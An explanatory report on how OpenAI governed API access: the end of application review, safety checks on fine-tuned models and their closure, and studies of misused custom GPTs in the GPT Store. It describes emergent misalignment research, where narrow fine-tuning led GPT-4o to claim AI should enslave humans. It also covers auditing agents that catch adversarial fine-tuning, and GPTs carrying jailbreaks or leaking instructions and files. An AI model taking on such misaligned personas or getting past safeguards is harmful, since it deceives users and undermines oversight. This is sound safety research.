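On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries and said its progress on safeguards had made this possible. By then it had models trained to follow instructions, so a developer could, for instance, ask one to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old without first showing it examples. OpenAI later reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred these models, which were also less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text.

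OpenAI also offered developers a free content filter and monitored the API for misuse. It banned some content outright, including political campaigning, spam and malware. It also banned adult content because its systems could not reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones. OpenAI said it hoped to relax some bans as those systems improved.

Anyone in a supported country could now start experimenting, but OpenAI still had to approve an application before it went live. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice-president, told Axios that the rate of misuse the company had identified was "really, really low".

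Outside researchers had already shown that GPT-3 could do serious harm. VentureBeat cited work by the Middlebury Institute, which found that the model could write text that might draw people into far-right extremism, and by a Georgetown University group that had used it to produce misinformation. These studies tested the model's capabilities, and Welinder was describing the misuse OpenAI had caught, so we can't tell from either how much misuse went unnoticed.

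### The misuse OpenAI had not predicted

Four months later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. This is compatible with Welinder's claim, since tens of thousands of developers were using the API. But much of the misuse was of kinds OpenAI had not prepared for.

OpenAI had built its rules and detection systems mainly around political disinformation and, for its code-writing model Codex, malware. But it also found people using GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies. It either hadn't anticipated such uses or hadn't expected them to be so common. It took longer to respond where it had no clear policy.

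OpenAI also found, in a pilot study of long-form writing, that one of its main precautions, limiting the length of outputs, had little effect on policy violations. It had set the limits because past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles, and it had asked every developer about output length on the review form. It came to think that short posts that spread misleading content, or made it look popular, might be the greater danger.

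OpenAI also found that academic tests often missed the problems it saw in practice. Some used multiple-choice questions, which are a poor guide to what a model will write in open-ended responses. OpenAI built its own tests and classifiers instead, and used the classifiers to remove harmful text from the training data of later models. It had filtered GPT-3's data less aggressively because it had thought of the model as a research project.

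In June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold language models, published a short set of recommendations, *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022). They recommended that providers ban harmful uses and enforce the bans, test models and document their weaknesses, and disclose what they learn about misuse. They also called for good working conditions for the people who review model outputs, including the right to opt out of a task.

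Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all praised the effort, but the recommendations are general and include no way to check whether a company follows them. Percy Liang, who directed a Stanford research centre on such models, welcomed them as a first step but said that universities, industry and civil society needed more of a voice. The recommendations list approving applications before they go live as one way to enforce a ban. OpenAI, which co-wrote them, stopped requiring this approval less than five months later.

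### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI ended pre-launch review in two steps. From 25 October 2022, developers still had to register their applications, but they could launch immediately if they followed OpenAI's policies and sent it a code identifying each end user. On 9 November, OpenAI dropped the registration requirement too and said it would monitor for violations both automatically and manually.

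OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, published in March 2023, lists the change among those made in the previous six months, which fits the earlier dates. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, published the same day, reported it as new, and the change is sometimes dated to that month.

A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI had approved the "overwhelming majority" of applications and that its monitoring had improved significantly over the previous year. The high approval rate is weak evidence that the reviews were unnecessary, because they may have deterred spammers from applying and led honest developers to add safeguards before they applied. OpenAI did not say how many applications it had rejected or required developers to change.

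Scale was a better argument for monitoring. By March 2021, GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications. Reading one day's output would have taken 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours. OpenAI could review 300 applications by hand, but it needed software to follow what they did after approval. Monitoring could also catch a developer who showed OpenAI one application and then ran another.

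However, monitoring usually finds a harmful application only after people have started using it, and it requires having the traffic to examine. In the same March 2023 announcement, OpenAI introduced a default 30-day limit on storing API data, with stricter options for some customers.

In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, several developers welcomed the faster launch, but one worried about spending months on an app and only then learning that it broke the rules. OpenAI had commercial reasons to accept these risks. It could now take on more developers without hiring more reviewers, and TechCrunch noted that the company was under growing pressure to make a profit after a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft.

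OpenAI still requires advance approval in some cases. Since 20 November 2026, platforms that give third parties direct access to its models have needed approval, though ordinary applications that use an OpenAI model have not. OpenAI has also reviewed listings in its own marketplaces.

### Structured access and its critics

Structured access is the theory that a lab can choose something between keeping a model secret and publishing it. The lab keeps the weights private, lets people use the model under set conditions, and changes those conditions as it learns more. The GPT-3 API was an early large-scale example.

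*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research to explain why publishing models had been the default. Researchers shared a model so that others could verify the work, much as a biologist might share a lab notebook. But a model is also a working tool, so anyone who downloads it to check a result can also put it to new uses.

Shevlane lists "risk disaggregation" and "iteration" among the API's strengths. Risk disaggregation means separating safer uses from more dangerous ones, so OpenAI could approve GPT Answers and refuse a tweet generator built on the same model. Iteration means adjusting the rules with experience, and OpenAI's changelog records nine revisions between February 2021 and November 2022. But these controls stop working once someone else publishes a comparable model, as had happened with GPT-2 when an undergraduate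 reproduced it during the staged release.

Critics object that structured access gives too much power to the lab. OpenAI wrote the rules, judged the applications and could cut off a business's access without warning. Some developers in the chatbot thread suspected that OpenAI had banned romantic conversations to protect its reputation. OpenAI also gave its partners special terms. Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, held an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

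Publishing the weights might not have spread power very widely, because so few organisations could afford to run the model, but several cloud companies could have hosted it and competed for customers. A developer rejected by one could then have gone to another. A stronger defence of keeping the weights private is that a lab can still share control over access, for example by letting developers appeal to an independent body. OpenAI now allows appeals, but it decides them itself.

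Structured access can also limit outside research. In 2020, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme but admitted very few researchers at first, and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. Those it admitted could study GPT-3's answers but not its weights. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that published weights help academics study how models work internally. Researchers also lacked data on how people used GPT-3, which Shevlane calls a "missed opportunity".

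In OpenAI's defence, researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of its first academic partners, published unflattering findings about GPT-3. In 2022 OpenAI also offered subsidised API credits to researchers who studied bias and misuse. But it still chose whom to support. Its current policy allows research and model evaluation but forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so an outsider who wants to test its safeguards may need OpenAI's permission.

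## Fine-tuning at OpenAI, from launch to wind-down

On 22 August 2023, nine months after it stopped approving applications in advance, OpenAI began letting developers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of its chat models. A developer could upload a file of examples, pay a few dollars and receive a customised model without speaking to anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI later adopted a rule that offering fine-tuning may call for a new risk assessment. In May 2026, it announced that it would close the fine-tuning service.

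### What customers could train

Suppose the online shop wants its help bot to answer every question about returns in the same short format. It can put this instruction in the system prompt, which is sent with each request. Or it can collect past customer messages, write an ideal reply to each, and upload the pairs. OpenAI then trains the model on them, which makes similar replies more likely. OpenAI's guide to this method, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones.

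OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, suggested using the service to make a model always answer in German, produce data in a fixed format or keep to a brand's tone. Some early testers trained their instructions into the model and cut their prompts by up to 90%, which made each request faster and cheaper. OpenAI also said a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could match or beat GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks. Training cost $0.008 per thousand tokens, so three passes through a 100,000-token file cost $2.40.

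Customers could already fine-tune the older GPT-3 models, but OpenAI was closing that service. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models and features it is retiring, every model customers had made with the old service would stop working on 4 January 2024. Customers had less than five months to train replacements.

OpenAI was slower to open fine-tuning for GPT-4, a feature also mentioned in the disputed 2022 account of what a safety board had approved. It had promised this for autumn 2023, but that November it instead set up an experimental programme and said that active users of GPT-3.5 fine-tuning would be able to apply as quality and safety improved. It said GPT-4 needed more work than GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning made a meaningful difference. In August 2024, OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o, a newer model, to all paying developers. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*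 shows that by October customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, could also fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, while fine-tuning of the original GPT-4 was still in public preview.

By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). Even 200,000 models would average almost 900 a day since the launch, too many for staff to examine one by one. One customer, the job site Indeed, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its recommendations to job seekers. This shortened its prompts by 80% and helped it increase its messages from under a million a month to about 20 million.

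OpenAI also worked directly with a few larger customers. Over several weeks, it helped SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, fine-tune GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. OpenAI reported a 35% improvement in the quality of conversation summaries and a 33% improvement in recognising what customers wanted. For Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, OpenAI changed every stage of the training process and trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law. Lawyers preferred the result to GPT-4 97% of the time. These figures come from a post advertising the service. Unlike with self-serve fine-tuning, OpenAI's own staff took part in the training, which matters for safety. They also did so later for the variants OpenAI offered to vetted security users.

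In May 2025, OpenAI added reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, a model that works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the customer writes a grader, a program that scores each answer the model tries, instead of supplying correct answers for the model to imitate. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A hospital's grader might give one point for the right diagnosis code and none for a wrong one. Because the customer decides what to reward, OpenAI cannot judge a fine-tuning job from example answers alone.

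### The checks from uploaded file to finished model

The research institute Stanford HAI (2024) argued in a policy brief that a closed model is much closer in risk to an open one if customers can fine-tune it through an API, because their training can weaken its safeguards. But a lab that hosts the model can still inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model before releasing it, and monitor its use. How much safer the hosted model is than an open one depends on how well those checks work.

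OpenAI and Microsoft both check the customer's training data first. At the 2023 launch, OpenAI ran the data through its Moderation API, the free filter it offers developers, and through a separate system based on GPT-4. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar check for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Azure, which screens for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm. If the check finds material above a set severity, the job fails before training starts. The customer receives a message naming the categories and isn't charged.

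If the file passes, the companies train the model and then test it, because training examples that look harmless can still produce a harmful one. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, which include threats, hate, sexual content involving minors, instructions for self-harm, advice on committing crimes, propaganda and the handling of sensitive data. If too few of the tested examples pass to meet the preset threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the developer which categories it failed.

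On Azure, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the fine-tuned model and looks for the same four kinds of harm as in the training data. Microsoft uses this approach for its base models too. If the model produces harmful content too often, the customer cannot deploy it and does not pay for the training.

Naming the failed categories helps an honest developer repair the model. If the shop's bot failed for harassment, the shop might find angry exchanges between staff and customers in its training data, remove them and train again. But neither company's guide gives the thresholds, so the shop would not know how close it had come to passing, and outsiders cannot tell how strict the tests are. Azure customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have adjusted the content filters on their other models.

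Microsoft runs the tests in a private workspace for each customer and does not store training data for the tests. The only result it logs is whether the customer may deploy the model. This protects confidential data such as the shop's customer messages, but if the model later causes harm, the log will be little help in finding out what the tests missed.

The last check is OpenAI's usual API monitoring while people use the model. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, and that it may restrict individual end users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks suspicious. It also advises developers to run their own tests, since testing against its 13 categories cannot establish that a model suits a particular job.

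### Harmless models that failed

Some developers said that these checks rejected ordinary work. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, one developer described training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into a list of analysis steps. The model failed OpenAI's safety tests. The developer then retrained with identical settings on an older dataset whose model had previously passed, and the new model failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this, and that developers might need to wait another day or two before retrying rejected jobs.

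Other developers complained about how OpenAI screened training files. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer had run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool and removed the few it flagged, but OpenAI still rejected the file as unsafe. The developer asked whether the fine-tuning service used a stricter filter or added up small risks across the whole file. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another developer reported the same error for jobs on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, despite using data they described as clean. Someone else in that thread complained that they had spent time and money on a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later.

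These accounts come from the developers themselves, most of whom did not show their data, so some of the rejections may have been correct. The data-analysis case is the most convincing because the same file and settings gave a different result, and because whoever replied treated it as a fault to fix. We can't tell from forum posts how common such errors were, because people whose models passed had little reason to post.

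The model itself can also vary. A 2025 study of 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, or saved versions of models, found that safety scores were unstable even when the training data were harmless. This is a problem for any test with a fixed threshold. Suppose a lab allowed up to 5% of answers in a category to fail, and two training runs on nearly the same data produced models with failure rates of 4% and 6%. The lab would approve one and block the other. It could also approve a model that had become less likely to refuse harmful requests but happened to score well when tested.

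A lab could reduce this problem by testing each model several times and with more questions. For a training job priced at $2.40, the tests could easily cost more than the training. They would also still miss harmful behaviour that the questions don't cover.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known example of such behaviour is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's API on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or AI.

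The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it wished for or thought about humans and AI. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The choice of questions affected the rate, which was about 6% on a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance.

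The researchers also trained two comparison models, one on secure code and one on the same flawed code, but with examples in which the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Neither became broadly misaligned, so the flaws in the code were not enough to cause the effect. A plausible explanation is that the original model had learned to act like an assistant that deceives its users, and continued to act that way on other subjects.

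The misaligned GPT-4o still refused most harmful requests, so a test that counted refusals could have missed much of the problem. A filter that searches training data for hate or violence would find little in computer code. Betley and colleagues trained and used the model, so it got past whatever checks OpenAI was running at the time.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions for extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and nearly always stayed coherent, which makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as the output of a damaged model. They found the effect even in a model with half a billion weights. Betley and colleagues published their work in *Nature* in January 2026 and reported misaligned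 answers in up to half of cases for some models.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found emergent misalignment after supervised fine-tuning on bad advice in several fields and after reinforcement learning on a reasoning model. They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was linked to the misaligned behaviour and could help predict it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour.

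These experiments don't show that ordinary customers were producing dangerous models. The researchers chose consistently bad data, and a shop that trains on its real replies would have to be very careless to do the same. But a business could do it by accident on a smaller scale, such as by training on old code full of security flaws. The internal signal Wang and colleagues found is more promising than a longer list of test questions, because it might reveal a problem in a subject nobody thought to test. Only someone with access to the model's internals can look for this signal, so on a hosted service the lab would have to do it.

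### What an automated auditor can catch

A lab could also have an AI agent investigate the whole fine-tuning job. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested such an agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. It could read the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning, and it gave each job a risk score. They ran more than 1,400 audits on models produced by eight known kinds of attack and five harmless fine-tuning projects.

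The best version caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. The test was difficult because basic moderation of the datasets could not detect the attacks. The agent had more trouble with harmless training that had accidentally made a model slightly less safe, which is probably the more common problem.

Whether a 1% false-positive rate is acceptable depends on what share of jobs are malicious. Suppose a lab receives 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious. The agent catches about 56 of those and misses 44. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless jobs, or 999. Of the roughly 1,055 flagged jobs, only about one in 19 is malicious.

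If the lab blocked every flagged job, it would stop 56 malicious customers but also turn away 999 honest ones, whose complaints would look much like those on OpenAI's forum. If people reviewed the flagged jobs instead, at half an hour each, the work would take around 530 hours, or 13 weeks for one full-time reviewer. A large company could manage that, provided that the reviewers can tell which jobs are malicious and have customers' permission to read their data.

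The result depends on the assumed number of malicious jobs. With 1,000 malicious jobs instead of 100, the agent would catch 562 and wrongly flag 990 harmless ones, so more than a third of the flagged jobs would be malicious. The 1% figure is also uncertain because Egler and colleagues estimated it from only five harmless projects. A lab's customers train models for thousands of purposes, some of which may look far more suspicious to an auditor.

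### The wind-down

OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning. Its current list of retirements includes three dates for the closure.

| Date | Who loses the ability to start training |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

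Two years earlier, OpenAI had predicted that the great majority of organisations would eventually develop customised models. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email explaining why the company changed course. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. The quoted passage does not mention safety, and there is no good evidence that safety was a reason for the decision.

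The explanation fits how customers had used the service. In 2023, OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning for following instructions, formatting and tone, and a better model can do all three with a well-written prompt. The shop from the earlier example could now probably get its short replies about returns by asking for them in the prompt. Sawers also quotes Rinat Abdullin, the founder of an AI consultancy, who thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with giving a model better instructions and tools.

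Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems, argues that a few companies with their own machine learning teams, such as the makers of the code editor Cursor, are training models more than ever, while most developers now improve the software around the model. Abdullin and Voss both work in businesses that benefit from this second approach, and Tessl, which published Sawers's article, also benefits from it.

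OpenAI had also made fine-tuning less attractive by not extending it to its newest models. In the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer noted that supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini. Both models were released in April 2025. By May 2026, customers had to choose between customising a year-old model and using a much better one without customisation. This may explain some of the fall in demand that OpenAI described.

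One developer in the same thread thought that OpenAI was ending the feature because it was short of computing power, and might bring it back once it had built more data centres. Another, in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suggested that the company wanted to save money, and said that the closure removed much of the appeal of its services. Neither offered evidence, though a fine-tuned model does need its own weights on OpenAI's computers, which can make it more expensive to serve than a model that all customers share.

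OpenAI promised that existing fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired the models they were based on. It was due to remove the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini on 23 October 2026. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and their fine-tuned versions follow on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the resulting model for eight days.

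Customers also got less notice for these last four models than they had reason to expect. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. It announced the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead, and gave no reason in its list. In May, someone in the wind-down thread had reassured others that GPT-4.1 was not yet on the list and would probably get six months' notice.

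The closure means that customers such as Indeed, which had built a large service around a fine-tuned model, have to rewrite their prompts and test a replacement. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models and says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using an old one. The closure also removes one way for customers to change how OpenAI's models behave, which reduces a risk for the company, whether or not that was a reason for the decision.

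### Fine-tuning at Anthropic and Google

Other labs have not followed OpenAI in winding down fine-tuning. Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent. Amazon introduced the Claude option in 2024 with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its generation, so customers may not be able to fine-tune Anthropic's most capable models.

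Developers who leave OpenAI can also train an open-weight model on their own machines. Sawers points to LoRA, which makes this much cheaper by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. When developers train their own models, no lab screens the data, tests the finished model or monitors how it is used. If many customers with unusual needs do this, OpenAI will have reduced the risk from its own models but not the number of customised models that nobody checks.

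## The GPT Store and the review of user-made chatbots

In 2023, the year it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning by developers, OpenAI also began letting people extend ChatGPT without changing the model's weights. It started with plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services. OpenAI introduced them in March to a small group of users and developers from a waiting list, and widened access later.

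On 6 November 2023, OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, which people could make without writing code. Some plugin developers were unhappy about the change, and Gizmodo quoted one who called plugins "superior to Custom GPTs". OpenAI discontinued plugins in April 2024, according to Coursera.

The GPT Store, a public marketplace for custom GPTs, opened on 10 January 2024. Coinspeaker's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store for Custom Chatbots* (2024) reported that OpenAI had postponed it from November to December and then to January. By the opening, users had made more than three million GPTs, compared with the roughly 300 GPT-3 applications that OpenAI had approved one by one.

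### What a creator can change

According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, the creator of a GPT can give it standing instructions, suggest opening questions, upload reference files and switch on tools such as web search or image generation. A tennis club could upload its rules and have a GPT answer members' questions from them. Creators cannot read other people's conversations with their GPT, so even a well-meaning creator may never learn that it gives bad answers.

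Creators can also add actions, which connect a GPT to an outside service through that service's API. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues) gives the example of a calendar assistant. Its creator describes the scheduling service in a structured file, which lists the details each call needs, such as an email address and preferred times. When a user asks for an appointment, the model takes these details from the message and requests the call, much as the online shop's bot requested a parcel lookup.

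The creator chooses which details the action requests. The calendar assistant could send the user's location to a scheduling service whose privacy policy says it does not collect precise locations. ChatGPT may first ask the user to approve a call to the service, but OpenAI does not audit or control what the service does with the data.

Employers can set tighter limits. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, a company can block GPTs made by outsiders or allow only those it has approved, and it can restrict the actions in its own GPTs to a list of web domains. People with personal accounts have no administrator to make these choices.

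### What OpenAI checked

OpenAI said it would use automated systems, human reviewers and user reports to find GPTs that broke its rules. The rules banned GPTs for purposes such as fraud and malware, as well as GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". OpenAI could block a GPT before publication or remove it later.

OpenAI's current instructions in *Sharing and publishing GPTs* mention automatic checks, but no human ones, before a GPT goes into the store. Creators may have to verify their identity through billing details or prove that they own a website. Every public action needs a valid link to a privacy policy. A creator whose GPT fails can change it or, in some cases, appeal. During an appeal, the creator can use the GPT privately but cannot edit or share it.

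A check before publication can go out of date. Creators can edit a GPT after publishing it, and the company that runs an outside service can change what an action returns without anyone editing the GPT.

The number of GPTs also makes human review expensive. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a five-minute human check costs about $1.25 in wages. At that rate, checking the 755,297 GPTs in the largest study of the store would cost about $944,000 and take one full-time reviewer more than 30 years. OpenAI could afford to do this once, but reviewers would also have to check later edits.

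### GPTs that advertised their misuse

For their study *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues searched the GPT Store for the 10,000 most common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024, because the store's homepage showed only about 200 GPTs. They then had a version of GPT-4o read each GPT's name, description and suggested questions, and score it against 11 kinds of forbidden use.

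In a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, about a quarter of the GPTs that this automated scoring placed above their cutoff were acceptable. Two researchers therefore checked all 3,166 GPTs above the cutoff and counted only those that both considered misused. This left 2,051, or 0.27% of the collection. The largest groups were illegal activity (710), fraud (544) and economic harm such as gambling (338). The most popular misused GPT, which promised to make AI-written text undetectable, had about 300,000 interactions and ranked 18th in the store's writing category.

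Some creators' behaviour would have looked suspicious even to someone who hadn't read their GPTs' descriptions. One made 97 GPTs for evading AI detectors in four hours. Another creator's "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" disappeared from the store around 31 July 2024, and three days later the same creator made "Vortex GPT". The researchers found five creators who replaced removed GPTs in this way, so OpenAI would have needed to monitor accounts as well as individual GPTs.

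The 0.27% figure is a minimum, because the method could only find GPTs whose public text revealed their purpose. To find some of the others, Shen and colleagues checked 26,275 web domains that appeared with GPTs, using a service that combines the verdicts of many security companies. They found 50 malicious domains on 446 GPTs. One creator used 21 GPTs to promote trading offers through a harmless-looking link that redirected to a phishing site. OpenAI had made creators prove they owned the domains on their profiles, but this doesn't show that a site is safe.

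Even if none of the 446 were among the 2,051, the total would rise only to 0.33%. An earlier study, *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), reviewed 1,000 GPTs by hand and identified eight misused ones, or 0.8%. Eight cases allow only a rough estimate, but they also suggest the true figure is above 0.27%.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the misused GPTs worked, by asking 1,314 of them their own suggested questions. Those that used no tools answered 77% of the questions in the illegal activity group but 46% in the hate speech group. The base model's safeguards therefore blocked many requests even when the creator had set the GPT up for misuse.

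GPTs that called outside services answered every question in the illegal activity group. In the economic harm group, they answered less often than GPTs without tools, and connection failures were a major reason. The researchers conclude that outside connections make misused GPTs more likely to answer, but only 49 of their 4,579 conversations used these connections without OpenAI's own tools, too few to show how large the effect is. An outside service could have this effect by supplying forbidden content so that the model doesn't have to write it. One GPT, for example, displayed pornography from a Japanese video service.

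### GPTs that failed when researchers tested them

Rodriguez and colleagues studied a much smaller group of 782 GPTs, which they found by searching the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". They tested these GPTs against OpenAI's rules on romance, privacy and academic dishonesty. They used GPT-4o to write five direct requests for each GPT, based on its description, and to judge the answers. A GPT failed if any of its five answers seemed to break the rule.

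By this standard, 459 of the GPTs, or 58.7%, failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. Popular GPTs were about as likely to fail as unpopular ones.

The automated judge agreed with a human on about 97.5% of a test set of only 40 answers. Small errors by the judge matter because a single bad answer was enough for a GPT to fail. If the judge wrongly rejected one acceptable answer in 100, about 5% of compliant GPTs would fail at least one of the five tests. This would hardly change the result for romantic GPTs, but it could account for much of the 7.4% failure rate among cybersecurity GPTs.

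The researchers left out requests disguised as fiction or role-play because, in a trial, the human judges agreed about those answers only slightly more often than chance would predict. They also did not test long conversations. Some GPTs that passed could therefore still fail in ordinary use.

The researchers then sent the same requests to ChatGPT without any customisation. They managed to repeat the test for 688 of the GPTs.

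| Result with the same requests | Number of GPTs |
|---|---|
| Custom GPT and GPT-4 both failed | 348 |
| Both passed | 292 |
| Only the custom GPT failed | 34 |
| Only GPT-4 failed | 14 |

GPT-4 also failed in 348 (91%) of the 382 cases where the custom GPT did, and the results for GPT-4o were almost the same. Most of these failures therefore came from the base models. However, some romantic GPTs also adopted a partner's personality or advertised similar chatbots on other sites, which the base models didn't do.

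In some of the 348 cases, ChatGPT itself may not have broken OpenAI's rules. The romance rule bans GPTs made for romantic companionship. ChatGPT fails the researchers' test if it plays a romantic part when asked, but it is not a GPT published for that purpose.

### Why 0.27% and 58.7% do not contradict each other

The two percentages measure different things. Shen and colleagues started with every GPT they could find and counted those whose public text showed a forbidden purpose. Rodriguez and colleagues tested GPTs on subjects where they expected problems, asked each one to break a rule, and counted those that did so at least once.

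A GPT designed to summarise documents would not be among the 2,051, because that is a legitimate purpose. But it would fail the second test if a student asked it for a complete essay to hand in and it wrote one. Rodriguez and colleagues found a widely used GPT that did much the same.

The 459 failures would amount to only 0.06% of the larger collection, so both results can easily be true of the same store. Neither figure measures the share of GPTs that harmed someone. To measure that, researchers would need to know what people asked and what they did with the answers, and only OpenAI has the conversations.

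### Security weaknesses and personal data

Other researchers looked at GPTs that might be legitimate but easy to attack. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* tested 50 GPTs for four weaknesses: revealing their instructions, revealing their uploaded files, abandoning their assigned task and giving forbidden answers. Tennis Insight had all four, while Art Mystic had none.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) extended this kind of testing to 14,904 GPTs. The study counted how many kinds of attack worked on each one and compared the results across store categories and levels of popularity. Such tests measure what an attacker could do, and the attack may harm the GPT's creator. For example, if a consultant uploads a private handbook, a user could get the GPT to reveal it.

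The same weakness can help investigators. One misused GPT answered a question about illegal activity that GPT-4o refused. Shen and colleagues extracted its hidden instructions and found a well-known jailbreak, a text meant to make the model ignore its safeguards.

The main evidence on personal data comes from a 2026 study by Carrillo and colleagues, who collected their own data in April 2024. They combined two collections into a set of 343,122 GPTs, of which 8,192 (about 2.4%) had actions. They could reliably read the action descriptions of 5,286 GPTs, which requested 44,102 pieces of information, an average of about eight each. They labelled 775 of these pieces by hand and used them to train a classifier that sorted the rest into 83 categories of personal data.

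About 35% of the requested items could include sensitive or identifying information, but only 15% of the corresponding privacy policies fully disclosed the data involved. Many of these requests are reasonable, since booking an appointment may require an email address. The low disclosure rate is more worrying, because most users couldn't have learned from the policy what they were sharing. OpenAI's publishing rules require a working link to a policy, which is much easier to check than the policy's accuracy.

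Carrillo and colleagues studied what data the actions were set up to request. They did not measure how often people sent that data or what the outside services did with it.

### How OpenAI responded to the findings

On 11 September 2024, Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, by far the largest wave of removals the researchers saw. Others disappeared gradually. The researchers reported another 247 in November and had not heard back when they submitted their paper.

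Rodriguez and colleagues had less success when they emailed their evidence to OpenAI. After five days, OpenAI replied that it was interested and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which they considered impractical for so many GPTs. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone, including some that simulated romantic partners or helped with academic cheating.

The difference may be due to the kind of evidence. OpenAI could confirm most of the first group's reports by reading a title and description. Many GPTs in the second group had done only what ChatGPT would do anyway, so removing them would have protected few people. But a search for "girlfriend" found GPTs that openly broke the romance rule, and OpenAI didn't need a new detection method to remove those.

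### Whether earlier review or a safer model would have worked better

| Problem | Review at listing | Safeguards in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Public text announces a forbidden use | Would catch most cases | Would block some answers |
| GPT presents itself as a romantic partner | Would catch openly labelled ones | Would have to restrict romantic role-play for everyone |
| GPT with a legitimate purpose writes a student's essay | Would usually miss it | Could refuse, but might also refuse honest requests |
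| Hidden instructions contain a jailbreak | Would catch it if OpenAI checked the instructions | Could resist the jailbreak |
| Profile links to a phishing site | Would need to follow redirects and repeat the check | Would have no effect |
| Action requests data its privacy policy omits | Could compare the two | Would have little effect |

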